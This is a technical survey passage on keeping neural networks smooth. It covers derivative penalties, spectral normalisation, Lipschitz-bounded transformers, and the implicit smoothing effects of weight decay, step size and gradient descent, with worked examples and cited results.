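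A network can curve sharply even when each of its connections is smooth. For example, if the first layer computes 10x and the second computes sin(z), the first layer's second derivative is 0 and the second layer's never exceeds 1, but the second derivative of the combined function, sin(10x), reaches 100. Bagrow proved that the average squared curvature of the whole network is at most a constant times the penalty, but the constant depends on how steep the layers are. Weighting each connection by its effect on the output reduced the average test error from 0.026 to 0.012 in a test with ten random starts.

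### Flat at every point and steep in between

Suppose no two training inputs are closer together than 2ρ. Let φ be a smooth function that equals 1 up to ½, then falls and reaches 0 at 1, and define

f(x) = Σ yᵢ φ(‖x − xᵢ‖/ρ)

This function equals yᵢ within ρ/2 of the training point xᵢ. It fits any labels exactly, including random ones, and all its derivatives are zero at every training point. Its Jacobian penalty, geometric complexity and curvature at the training points are therefore all zero, whatever the value of λ. The function may be extremely steep between the points, and it predicts 0 for any input further than ρ from all of them. So a derivative penalty evaluated at the training points cannot, by itself, prevent memorisation.

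Training nevertheless does not seem to produce such solutions. Varga and colleagues tested the objection on real and synthetic tasks and found that gradient descent did not reach them. Hoffman and colleagues found that the Jacobian norm was also low on test images, where the penalty had not been applied.

A small example suggests why. Suppose there are two training points, x = 0 with target 0 and x = 1 with target 1, a penalty with λ = 0.1, and a ReLU network with no kink between the points. The function is a straight line between x = 0 and x = 1, and the best such line has slope 0.71 and a total objective of 0.071. A sudden step halfway would reduce the objective to zero, but no small change in the weights puts a kink between the points, so the line is a local minimum and gradient descent stays there. In general, a linear piece that covers several training points cannot become flat at one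 of them without becoming flat at all of them, which worsens the fit if their labels differ. This explanation is only partial, because large networks start with kinks between many of their training points. Ordinary training also favours smooth functions, even without a penalty.

Evaluating the penalty between the training points removes the solution with zero penalty. If two points with labels 0 and 1 are a distance D apart, any function that fits both has an average squared slope of at least 1/D² along the line joining them, and only a steady climb achieves this minimum. A step of width w has an average squared slope of 1/(wD). With D = 1 and w = 0.01, the penalty is 100 for the step and 1 for the steady climb. Fitting random labels then incurs a large penalty, because they often differ between close neighbours.

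Adding noise to the inputs widens the flat region around each training point, but the function can still be steep between points whose noise clouds are well apart. Penalising the average squared slope over the whole input space also fails, because in many dimensions the narrow bumps that defeat the bound of Munn and colleagues add almost nothing to this average. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos found the same weakness in models built from products of one-dimensional splines, which could fit every training example while keeping the average exponentially small.

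Their remedy is to integrate the squared slope over a small cube around each training point, with an adjustable half-width. This penalty improved their spline models on all six datasets, and fitting the training data closely harmed those models less than networks. The spline models were not always better than the networks. On a robot-arm dataset with 21 inputs, their relative error was 0.240, against 0.049 for the best network. In 21 dimensions, a cube of half-width 0.1 fills about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the unit cube, so even 250 of them cover almost none of the space. Penalties on the weights, such as those of Moody and Rögnvaldsson or Bagrow, do not depend on where one evaluates the function, because a steep step needs large weights wherever it lies.

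## Limits on the steepness of each layer

A limit on the weights restricts the function at every input, unlike a derivative penalty, which is applied only at the training points. The usual approach is to limit the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

Each layer stretches the distance between two inputs by at most its spectral norm, and a ReLU never increases that distance, so the product of the layers' spectral norms bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. A residual block outputs x + g(x), so the distance between two outputs is at most the distance between the inputs plus the distance between the two values of g. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, therefore bound the block's constant by 1 + L, where L is the constant of g. If L = 1 in each of 20 successive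 blocks, the bound for all 20 together is 2²⁰, about a million.

### Penalising the largest stretching factor

A matrix stretches vectors by different factors in different directions. These factors are its singular values, and the largest is the spectral norm. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added (λ/2) Σ σ(W)² to the training loss, where σ(W) is the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix W and the sum runs over the layers. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squares of all the singular values, so it reduces the stretching in every direction, including those that carry useful information about the input.

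The gradient of the penalty for one layer is λσuvᵀ, where v is the unit vector that W stretches most and u is the unit vector in the direction of Wv. Power iteration finds both. Because the weights change little between updates, Yoshida and Miyato started each run from the previous v and found that one iteration per update was enough.

They trained four image classifiers, each with batches of 64 and again with batches of 4,096 examples. With large batches, which usually harm generalisation, the spectral penalty gave the highest test accuracy for all four, between 0.8 and 2.6 percentage points above weight decay. With small batches, weight decay was slightly more accurate on the two CIFAR-100 networks, and the spectral penalty was slightly more accurate on the other two. The spectral penalty had the smallest generalisation gap in five of the eight combinations of classifier and batch size.

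### Setting the norm directly

In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) fixed each layer's spectral norm at exactly 1 instead of using a penalty. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix W by its spectral norm σ(W), so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Training differentiates through the division.

This limit on each layer's steepness was designed for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator separates real and generated images perfectly with a sudden step, it is flat at the generated images, and the generator gets no information about how to improve. A discriminator whose slope cannot exceed 1 has to rise gradually between the two groups.

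Gouk and colleagues let the optimiser take an ordinary step, then rescale any matrix whose norm exceeds a chosen limit. Other methods change the individual stretching factors. The table shows how these methods affect two small layers, with the limit set to 1 for methods that have one.

| Method | Factors 4, 2, 0.5 become | Factors 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 become |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, one step of 10% | 3.6, 1.8, 0.45 | 0.72, 0.36, 0.09 |
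| Spectral penalty, one step of 10% | 3.6, 2, 0.5 | 0.72, 0.4, 0.1 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.5, 0.125 | 1, 0.5, 0.125 |
| Rescaling after each update | 1, 0.5, 0.125 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 |
| Orthogonalisation | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Capping | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 |

Gouk and colleagues found that their limit on its own did about as well as other regularisers, and that combining it with those regularisers improved the results. The generalisation gap was very small under a tight limit and widened as they loosened the limit. A small gap alone is weak evidence of good predictions, because a network that fits the training data badly can also have a small gap.

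Gouk and colleagues also found an error in how earlier methods treat convolutional layers. Yoshida and Miyato, and later Miyato and colleagues, arrange the filter weights in a matrix with one row per output channel and compute the norm of that matrix. Take a single 3 × 3 filter whose nine weights are all ⅓. Its row has length 1, so the calculated norm is 1, which would mean that the layer never stretches its input. But on an evenly bright image, the layer triples the brightness everywhere except at the edges. Ten such layers could stretch a vector by a factor of almost 3¹⁰, about 59,000, although the calculated bound for the network is 1. Gouk and colleagues run power iteration with the convolution itself and its transpose, which gives the correct norm with little extra computation.

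### Orthogonal layers

An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so all its stretching factors are 1. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to keep a layer orthogonal during training. The Cayley transform starts from a matrix B with Bᵀ = −B and computes (I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹, which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, B has off-diagonal entries t and −t, and the result is a rotation by 2 arctan(t/2), so t = 2 gives a quarter turn. No finite t gives a half turn, so the transform cannot produce every orthogonal matrix.

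Björck's method instead repeatedly corrects an arbitrary matrix. In its simplest form, each round replaces each stretching factor s of the matrix with s(3 − s²)/2. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

The main weakness of layer limits in ReLU networks is that some gentle functions need steep layers, and orthogonal layers do not remove it. A two-layer ReLU network that computes |x| has a product of spectral norms of at least 2, so it cannot satisfy a limit of 1 on both layers. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, note that this problem motivated networks that sort their hidden values instead of applying a ReLU. Such a network can compute |x| with a first layer that sends x to (x, −x)/√2. Sorting puts the larger value first and gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a second layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 outputs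 exactly |x|. Both layers have spectral norm 1, and sorting never increases the distance between two vectors.

### Layer limits and gradient penalties on the two moons

Rosca and colleagues compared spectral normalisation with a gradient penalty on the Two Moons problem. They used 50 training points and a four-layer network with 100 units in each hidden layer. Limiting every layer to spectral norm 1 severely reduced accuracy, but penalising the slope near the training data did not. The gradient penalty also left the spectral norms of the individual layers much larger. The researchers measured the steepest slope in each of 2,500 small squares and found that the gradient penalty had flattened the function mainly around the data, whereas spectral normalisation had flattened it everywhere.

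They give two reasons for the damage. First, layer limits restrict the function over the whole input space, including where there are no data. This matters most for inputs such as photographs, which occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Second, layer limits prevent a network from making one layer steep and compensating in another.

*The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks* (Couellan, 2019) uses a network of two weights to illustrate how limiting each layer separately reduces flexibility. Requiring |w₁| ≤ 1 and |w₂| ≤ 1 confines the weights to a square, while requiring |w₁w₂| ≤ 1 also permits w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. In a ReLU network, the second condition adds no new functions, because dividing one layer's weights by 10 and multiplying the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Any advantage must therefore come from easier training. Couellan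 found a lower validation error on a small housing dataset when he penalised the product instead of each layer separately. But the product was 12.3 with his penalty and 10.0 with no penalty, so the gain did not come from a tighter bound.

The more important restriction is on the product of the layers' steepnesses. A limit on every layer rules out steep layers, whereas a gradient penalty allows them as long as the function they compute together is gentle near the data, as with |x|.

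Even so, a ReLU network with limits of 1 can have any decision boundary that an unlimited one can. Dividing each layer's weights by its spectral norm, and adjusting the biases to match, divides the final score by a constant and leaves its sign unchanged. The poor accuracy therefore probably came largely from the loss function. If the nearest points of opposite classes are 0.3 apart, a score with slope at most 1 can be at best 0.15 at one and −0.15 at the other. At such small scores, cross-entropy gives correct and incorrect points almost equal weight. Its slope with respect to the score is 0.46 for a point that is right by 0.15 and 0.54 for one that is wrong by 0.15. At scores of 3 and −3 the slopes are 0.05 and 0.95, so training concentrates on the mistakes. Consistent with this explanation, Rosca and colleagues obtained a much better fit when they raised the limit to 10 or rescaled the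 data.

Miyato and colleagues point out a drawback of gradient penalties in GANs: they act only near the current real and generated images, and the generated images change throughout training. In their experiments, high learning rates made training unstable with a gradient penalty but not with spectral normalisation. Rosca and colleagues found that spectral normalisation works poorly with high momentum, which carries much of each update into the next.

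### Why self-attention has no global bound

Self-attention replaces each part of the input, called a token, with a weighted average of all the tokens. In the standard version, the weights depend on products between tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose the tokens are single numbers, and token xᵢ gives token xⱼ a weight proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). If the tokens are 0, t and −t, the first token gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0. If the first token moves slightly above 0, the weights shift towards t, and they shift faster when t is larger. The slope of its output at 0 is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. Since t can be any size, no constant limits the slope for all inputs.

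Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the size of its inputs is limited, but the constant depends on that limit. Kim and colleagues instead computed the attention weights from squared distances between tokens. This version has a finite constant if the same matrix transforms both tokens, but their bound still grows with sequence length. *LipsFormer* (2023), an image transformer design, uses the angle between tokens because sharing the matrix worsens performance. It also multiplies the output of each of its M residual blocks by 1/M before adding the block's input. If no block has a constant above κ before this scaling, the bound is (1 + κ/M)ᴹ, which never exceeds e^κ however deep the network is.

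### Training a transformer under a Lipschitz limit

*LipsFormer* does not limit the weight matrices during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, did so for language models. They changed the architecture in three ways:

- Each residual connection outputs (1 − 1/N)x + (1/N)·block(x) in a network of N layers, so a block with constant 1 does not raise the bound.
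- Attention divides the products between tokens by their dimension d instead of by √d, which gives it a constant of 1 if the tokens have size at most 1.
- They removed layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden values and is not Lipschitz.

The researchers rescaled or capped each weight matrix after every update. They used Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known spectral norm, so they could calculate how strongly to cap the weights to stay within the limit. In 2,400 smaller training runs, Muon gave lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than the more common AdamW.

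The table gives results for transformers with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text. The weight limit applies to a spectral norm adjusted for the matrix's shape, and accuracy is measured on held-out text.

| Weight limit | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (standard design) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |

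The model with a bound of 10 was about half as accurate as the standard one. Matching the standard model required four times as much training text, and the resulting bound of 10²⁶⁴ is far too large to be a useful guarantee. However, the weight limits stopped the modified architecture from diverging during training and kept its hidden values small. Those small values suggest that the model operates far from the worst case that the bound describes, but they do not measure its actual slope.

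A small transformer trained on Shakespeare's text under a tight bound of less than 2 reached a loss of 1.29, lower than the 1.47 of a larger baseline. Newhouse and colleagues warn, though, that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

### A split product for regression

Shi and colleagues used a tighter bound, the split spectral norm product. The tent function ½ − |x − ½| shows the difference, since its only slopes are 1 and −1. A ReLU network computes it with the units ReLU(x − ½) and ReLU(½ − x), and the product of the network's spectral norms is 2. Composing ten copies gives the same tent but raises the product to 1,024. The two units are never on together, because their inputs are exact opposites. The split spectral norm product therefore uses only sets of units that contain no such opposite pair, and takes the largest spectral norm among the corresponding parts of each matrix. It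 gives 1 for both the single tent and the ten composed copies.

Shi and colleagues proved that limiting this product need not limit accuracy if the true function is smooth enough. Let s be roughly the number of derivatives the function has, and d the number of inputs. When s > d/2 + 1, a sufficiently deep network of fixed width and fixed split product can approximate the function as closely as desired. In earlier constructions for deep networks, the product had to grow with the accuracy. The usual approximation of x² adds up sawtooth functions whose slope doubles at each step. They avoid the growth partly by using sawtooths of slope 1 and ever smaller height instead.

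Their estimator minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the split product. With suitable λ and depth, its expected squared error shrinks like n^(−2s/(2s+d)) as the number of examples n grows, where s measures smoothness and d is the number of inputs. This rate is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. The expected Lipschitz constant also stays bounded as the network deepens. The smoothness condition is mild for two inputs, where s must exceed 2, but with 100 inputs s must exceed 51.

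In the simulations, they fitted networks of width 8 to three known functions with one or two inputs, at four noise levels, and repeated each setting 100 times. They chose the depth and λ using a validation set. They measured sensitivity as the largest change in output per unit change in input over a fine grid. With 500 examples, the penalty lowered sensitivity in all 24 settings, by 31% to 75%. The table shows four of these settings, with test error measured as the squared distance from the true function.

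| True function | Inputs | Noise | Error (×10⁻³), no penalty | Error (×10⁻³), penalty | Sensitivity, no penalty | Sensitivity, penalty | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated composition | 1 | 0.4 | 11.0 | 11.3 | 34.3 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
| Repeated composition | 2 | 0.4 | 41.2 | 34.4 | 25.0 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Product of waves | 2 | 0.1 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 33.0 | 15.1 | 6.3 |
| Sum of waves | 1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

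The penalised network had lower error in all 12 settings with two inputs, by up to 26%, but the unpenalised network had lower error in 10 of the 12 settings with one input. Shi and colleagues describe the accuracy of the two networks as comparable. In the first row, the unpenalised network is almost three times as steep as the true function but slightly more accurate, so its steep parts must cover too little of the input range to affect the average error much.

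### What layer limits are used for

Most current applications need a guarantee about sensitivity for its own sake. Certified robustness aims to prove that no small disturbance can change a prediction. A bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant proves this without a search for attacks, because no disturbance smaller than m/(√2 L) can change the prediction, where m is the right class's lead over the runner-up. Newhouse and colleagues trained two simple CIFAR-10 networks with the same accuracy, about 45%, but with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. For the same lead, the guaranteed distance is about 500 times larger for the first network. Its accuracy also fell more slowly under actual attacks.

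GANs still use spectral normalisation. For example, *Physics-informed, Generative Adversarial Design of Funicular Shells* (2026) applies it to the discriminator of a network that designs shell structures. Limiting the Lipschitz constant can also make a network invertible. If g has a Lipschitz constant below 1, x can be recovered from y = x + g(x) by repeatedly replacing the current guess with y − g(guess), because each round multiplies the error by at most that constant. Kim and colleagues used their bounded attention to build invertible transformers in this way.

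Robot control needs smooth models because the controller plans by following the model's slopes. Moore, Lee and Chen (2026), in *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, trained networks to predict the motion of a four-legged robot, whose feet hit the ground abruptly. Each layer learns its own limit on steepness, and a penalty applies only when the product of the limits exceeds a budget, because they consider a strict limit of 1 on every layer too restrictive. On tasks where standard networks failed in all five attempts, the smoother ones succeeded in all five. The researchers deliberately gave up some physical accuracy for smoothness, since real contact forces change suddenly.

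## How training favours smooth functions without a penalty

Neural networks often learn smooth functions even without a roughness penalty or a limit on the steepness of their layers. Part of the reason is weight decay, which acts only on the size of the weights. The rest is gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly moving its weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For two-layer ReLU networks with one input, one can work out most of these effects by hand.

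### Weight decay adds up the kinks

Take the network f(x) = Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢx + bᵢ) + c, and let weight decay charge it ½ Σ (aᵢ² + wᵢ²), leaving the biases free. Rescaling a unit, by multiplying wᵢ and bᵢ by a positive number and dividing aᵢ by it, changes the charge but not the function. Because (|aᵢ| − |wᵢ|)² is never negative,

½ (aᵢ² + wᵢ²) ≥ |aᵢ||wᵢ|

and the two sides are equal when |aᵢ| = |wᵢ|. Rescaling can always produce this balance. After balancing every unit, the total charge is Σ|aᵢ||wᵢ|, the path norm.

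With one input, the path norm equals the total change in slope along the curve, provided that no two kinks coincide. Mathematicians write that total as ∫|f″(x)| dx, where a kink contributes the size of its jump. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, made the statement exact. The lowest charge at which a network of unlimited width can compute f is

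max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The second quantity, the boundary term, is the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the two far ends. It accounts for the weights the network needs to build straight lines out of ReLUs. The line f(x) = x never bends, but writing it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) takes output weights of 1 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 2. The boundary term is also |1 + 1| = 2.

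To derive the formula, we can rescale every unit so that its input weight is 1 or −1, which makes the charge Σ|aᵢ|. A unit with its kink at t then opens to the right, as a·ReLU(x − t), or to the left, as a·ReLU(t − x). Both change the slope by a at t. The right-opening unit adds a to the slope at the far right, and the left-opening unit adds −a to the slope at the far left. The charge is therefore at least the larger of the total change in slope and the absolute value of the sum of the two end slopes.

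A network can also reach this minimum. Where the slope changes by s, a right-opening and a left-opening unit can share the change in any proportion, for a total charge of |s|. Depending on the proportion, they add anything from −|s| to |s| to the sum of the end slopes. Suitable divisions therefore produce the required end slopes at no extra charge, unless the sum of those slopes exceeds ∫|f″| in absolute value. In that case the network needs additional units, and the charge rises to the boundary term.

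The boundary term disappears if the network has an extra linear connection from input to output that weight decay does not penalise. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, also show that the balancing holds at any depth, so every ReLU unit in a network that minimises the loss plus weight decay has input and output weight vectors of equal length. Weight decay then acts like a penalty on the product of the two lengths. Shrinking a small product v to zero lowers this penalty in proportion to v, whereas it would lower a squared penalty only in proportion to v², so weight decay tends to set all of a unit's weights to zero.

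### Kinks where the spline would curve

The smoothing spline penalises ∫f″² instead of ∫|f″|. A change in slope of s, spread evenly over a distance d, adds s²/d to the spline penalty but adds s to ∫|f″| whatever the distance. The spline penalty therefore favours spreading a bend over as long a distance as the data allow, while weight decay penalises a sudden kink and a gentle bend equally if the total change in slope is the same.

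For example, take three points at x = −1, 0 and 1 with heights 1, 0 and 1. The curve through them with the smallest ∫f″² is a natural cubic spline, whose second derivative rises linearly from 0 to 3 at the middle point and falls back to 0. Its ∫f″² is 6. Its slope rises from −1.5 to 1.5, so its ∫|f″| is 3. The function |x| also passes through the points. Its slope changes only from −1 to 1, so its ∫|f″| is 2, the lowest possible value. Weight decay therefore favours |x|, but the spline penalty excludes it because its ∫f″² is infinite.

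Savarese and colleagues proved that joining neighbouring points with straight lines always gives an exact fit with the lowest possible penalty, if one chooses the slopes beyond the outermost points well. Other exact fits often have the same penalty. Savarese's team fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 units and a tiny amount of weight decay. Both networks reached the minimum penalty of 4.35 but computed visibly different functions, because wherever the slope keeps increasing or keeps decreasing, it can change all at once or gradually for the same penalty. Parhi and Nowak describe all the solutions, for exact or inexact fits, as mixtures of piecewise linear functions that each have fewer kinks than there are data points.

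*Implicit Bias in Wide Neural Networks* (Montúfar, 2021) studied very wide two-layer networks with one input, trained without weight decay. It found that gradient descent fits the data exactly while keeping the change from the network's initial function smooth, as measured by a weighted integral of the change's squared second derivative. The weighting depends on the distribution of the initial weights. The same architecture can therefore produce spline-like curves or functions with few kinks, depending on its initialisation and training.

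### Several inputs and the Radon transform

A ReLU unit with two inputs bends along a line. With d inputs, it bends along a hyperplane, the set of points x where w·x = b for some direction w and offset b. The Radon transform Rf(w, b) is the integral of f over that hyperplane. Medical scanners use the two-dimensional version. Each X-ray measures the total density along one line through the body, and a computer reconstructs the image from many of these measurements.

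Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, used the transform to extend the weight decay result to several inputs. For a two-layer ReLU network, the Laplacian at a point x collects the weights of all the units whose hyperplanes pass through x. This way of collecting weights has a known inverse, so the Laplacian determines how much weight the network needs on each hyperplane. Adding up the sizes of those weights gives the lowest charge:

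‖f‖ = γ ∫∫ |∂ᵈ⁺¹Rf(w, b)/∂bᵈ⁺¹| dw db, with γ = 1 / (2(2π)ᵈ⁻¹)

The formula holds when the number of inputs is odd, f is smooth and approaches zero far from the origin, and the network has an unregularised linear connection. With one input, each hyperplane is a single point and the transform is f itself. Each bend counts twice, once for each direction, but γ is ½, so the formula reduces to ∫|f″|.

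This measure is large for narrow spikes, whatever the number of inputs. Making a function ten times narrower without changing its height multiplies the measure by ten. For example, with three inputs, the measure is about 46 for the bump (1 − r²)², where r is the distance from the centre and the function is zero beyond r = 1, and about 463 for a copy with radius 0.1. By contrast, narrow bumps add almost nothing to the average squared slope when there are three or more inputs. Ongie and colleagues point out that if the measure used fewer than d + 1 derivatives, where d is the number of inputs, it would be lowest for a fit made of spikes on the data points.

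Requiring so many derivatives also excludes some harmless functions. With d inputs, a two-layer network can represent the bump (1 − r²)ᵏ with finite total weight only if k is at least (d + 1)/2, so with 99 inputs k must be at least 50. With two or more inputs, a typical piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region needs infinite total weight. This is partly because the network is restricted to two layers. Ongie and colleagues give a function of two inputs that a three-layer network can compute with small weights, but that two-layer networks of any width can approximate ever more closely only if their total weight grows without limit.

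Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, proved that the problem of minimising the misfit plus this penalty over all functions always has a solution that is a two-layer ReLU network plus a linear function, with no more units than training examples. This is the counterpart of the cubic spline result for ∫f″². A two-layer network with at least as many units as examples can therefore reach the same minimum as an infinitely wide one, though gradient descent may stop at worse weights.

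### Slow waves before fast ones

Gradient descent tends to fit the low frequencies in the data first, a tendency called spectral bias. Its origin can be seen in a simplified network, f(x) = Σ aᵢ ReLU(x − tᵢ), with many closely spaced kinks tᵢ. Suppose only the output weights aᵢ are trained, with squared error on evenly spaced data, and let r(x) be the remaining error, the target minus the output. One step of gradient descent changes each aᵢ in proportion to the sum of r(x) ReLU(x − tᵢ) over the data, and the output changes by the sum of the ReLUs weighted by those changes.

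Both sums amount to integrating twice, because the second derivative of a ReLU is a spike at its kink. Apart from a straight line, integrating sin(wx) twice gives −sin(wx)/w², and integrating twice more gives sin(wx)/w⁴. If the remaining error is a wave of frequency w, each training step therefore removes a share of it proportional to 1/w⁴. After training time t, in suitable units, the network has learned a share 1 − exp(−t/w⁴) of the wave. The table compares this with the share a smoothing spline keeps when λ = 0.01.

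| Frequency w | Learned by t = 100 | Learned by t = 10,000 | Kept by the spline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

Stopping training at time t has roughly the effect of a spline penalty with λ = 1/t. A network also learns most random noise late, because little of the noise lies at low frequencies. This fits an observation from earlier work, cited in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), that gradient descent needs much longer to overfit when the labels are noisy. Spectral bias only delays the learning of high-frequency waves, though, and by t = 10,000 the network has learned most of the wave with frequency 10. As with the spline, stopping early helps only if the true function varies slowly.

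Training the biases as well weakens the effect. The derivative of a unit's output with respect to its bias is a step function, which corresponds to integrating once instead of twice, so at high frequencies the rate at which the network learns frequency w falls like 1/w² instead of 1/w⁴. Initialisation also matters, because a network that starts close to the zero function has no high-frequency components to remove. In Dherin and colleagues' experiments, common initialisation schemes gave functions close to zero, and closer still with more layers. When they fitted a large ReLU network to ten points on a parabola, the function started almost flat and gradually grew more complex.

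### Large steps cannot settle in sharp minima

At each step, gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the step size, or learning rate, η, which determines the minima where training can settle. Near a minimum, moving a distance u in a direction of weight space with curvature κ raises the loss by ½κu². One step of gradient descent changes u to (1 − ηκ)u. The distance shrinks if κ is below 2/η. If κ is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and the distance grows. With η = 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum whose curvature exceeds 20 in any direction. In the earlier example f(x) = a · max(0, bx), it can settle at a = 1 and b = 1, where the curvature is 4, but not at a = 10 and b = 0.1, where it is about 200.

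Although these two settings compute the same function, the limit can restrict functions as well as weights. In *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry showed that it does so for two-layer ReLU networks with one input, because a function that bends a lot has high loss curvature even with the flattest weights that compute it.

The argument assumes a network that fits all its training points exactly, with half the mean squared error as the loss. The loss curvature along a direction in weight space is then the squared rate of change of the output along that direction, averaged over the training points. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the largest curvature is at least the squared length of the average gradient of the output with respect to the weights.

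Now take a right-opening unit with its kink at t. Let P be the share of the data beyond t, D the average distance of those points from t, and M their average position. The average gradient has the entry wPD for the output weight a, aPM for the input weight w and aP for the bias. The sum of their squares is

w²P²D² + a²P²(1 + M²) ≥ 2|a||w| · P²D√(1 + M²)

by the same inequality that balances the weights under weight decay. The output bias adds 1. Let g(t) be P²D√(1 + M²), computed from the data to the right of t or from the data to the left, whichever is smaller. The largest curvature is then at least 1 + 2∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx. Since it cannot exceed 2/η,

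∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½

A larger step size therefore allows less bending. The limit is much stricter in the middle of the data than near the edges. For data spread evenly from −1 to 1, g is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.0013 at x = 0.8. With η = 0.1, a single kink can change the slope by at most about 68 at the centre and about 7,000 at x = 0.8. Beyond the outermost data points, g is zero, so there is no limit.

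Mulayoff and colleagues tested the prediction by training from the same starting weights with different step sizes. Larger step sizes gave smoother functions, especially near the centre of the data, and the loss curvature where training stopped was almost exactly 2/η. In another run, they tripled the step size once gradient descent was close to a minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended in a different minimum with a smoother function. Even with a large step size, the function could still bend strongly outside the data. The bound above assumes that no kink lies exactly on a training point, an assumption that very smooth fits often violate. A second version of the bound covers that case with an extra term, which is small if the network has not many more units than it needs.

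### Step size and noisy labels

A function that fits noisy labels exactly is steep and bends sharply. With n evenly spaced points from 0 to 1 and errors of typical size σ, its slopes are about σn and change by a similar amount at each point, so the total change in slope is about σn². Under the bound of Mulayoff and colleagues, gradient descent can settle on such a function only if the step size η is at most of order 1/n², which is about one millionth for 1,000 points. Qiao and colleagues proved that this limit holds for any number of units in the network.

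With a larger step size, gradient descent has to stop short of an exact fit. The remaining errors add a second term to the loss curvature. Qiao and colleagues showed that the limit on bending still holds but is looser by an amount that grows with the noise and with the network's distance from the true function. In the interior of the data, the mean squared distance from the true function then shrinks like n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of data points, so 32 times as much data cuts it by a factor of roughly 16. No method can do much better if the only thing known about the true function is a limit on its total change in slope. Kernel ridge regression, which covers very wide networks whose weights barely move, provably does worse.

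The n^(−4/5) rate assumes that training ends with a loss below the noise variance, which Qiao and colleagues observed in their experiments but could not guarantee. Too large a step size leaves a function too straight to follow the data, and test error was lowest at an intermediate step size. The proofs cover only functions of one input. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023) obtains a similar bound for several inputs by replacing f″ with the Laplacian, although flat minima can still overfit when there are many inputs.

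### Geometric complexity under ordinary training choices

In deeper networks, a flat minimum also limits how steep the function is at the training points. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, so the output depends on x only through Wx. Let δ be the gradient of the output with respect to Wx. The gradient with respect to x is Wᵀδ, and the gradient with respect to W has length ‖δ‖‖x‖. Therefore

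‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (spectral norm of W) × ‖∇_W f‖ / ‖x‖

If a network fits the data and the loss is flat, the gradients of its output with respect to the weights are small. The gradient with respect to the input x is then also small, unless the first-layer weight matrix W has a very large spectral norm or x has a very small norm. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) uses the product Wx to link flat minima to small input gradients. Dherin and colleagues derived a similar inequality that combines all the layers.

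Gradient descent with step size h approximately follows the path that infinitely small steps would take on the loss plus (h/4) times the squared length of the loss gradient. Larger steps therefore favour regions where the loss is less steep. Under some conditions on the layers, this should lower geometric complexity, the average squared size of the Jacobian at the training points.

Their experiments with image classifiers were consistent with this. Geometric complexity fell as they strengthened weight decay, a flatness penalty on the squared norm of the loss gradient, or a penalty on the layers' spectral norms. It also fell when they trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with no penalty but with a larger learning rate or smaller batches. All the networks in that comparison reached zero training loss, and those with lower geometric complexity had higher test accuracy. In the main experiments, they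 used plain gradient descent on random batches and changed one setting at a time. They repeated most of these experiments with momentum or with Adam, another common optimiser, and reached very similar conclusions.

Some of the drop under weight decay may come merely from smaller scores. Dherin and colleagues also found that geometric complexity fell as they randomised a larger share of the training labels, although an exact fit to noisy labels has to be steeper. The two can be consistent if the networks had not yet fitted the wrong labels at the time of measurement. Low geometric complexity would then indicate that a network has learned less.

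### Does gradient descent look for the smoothest fit?

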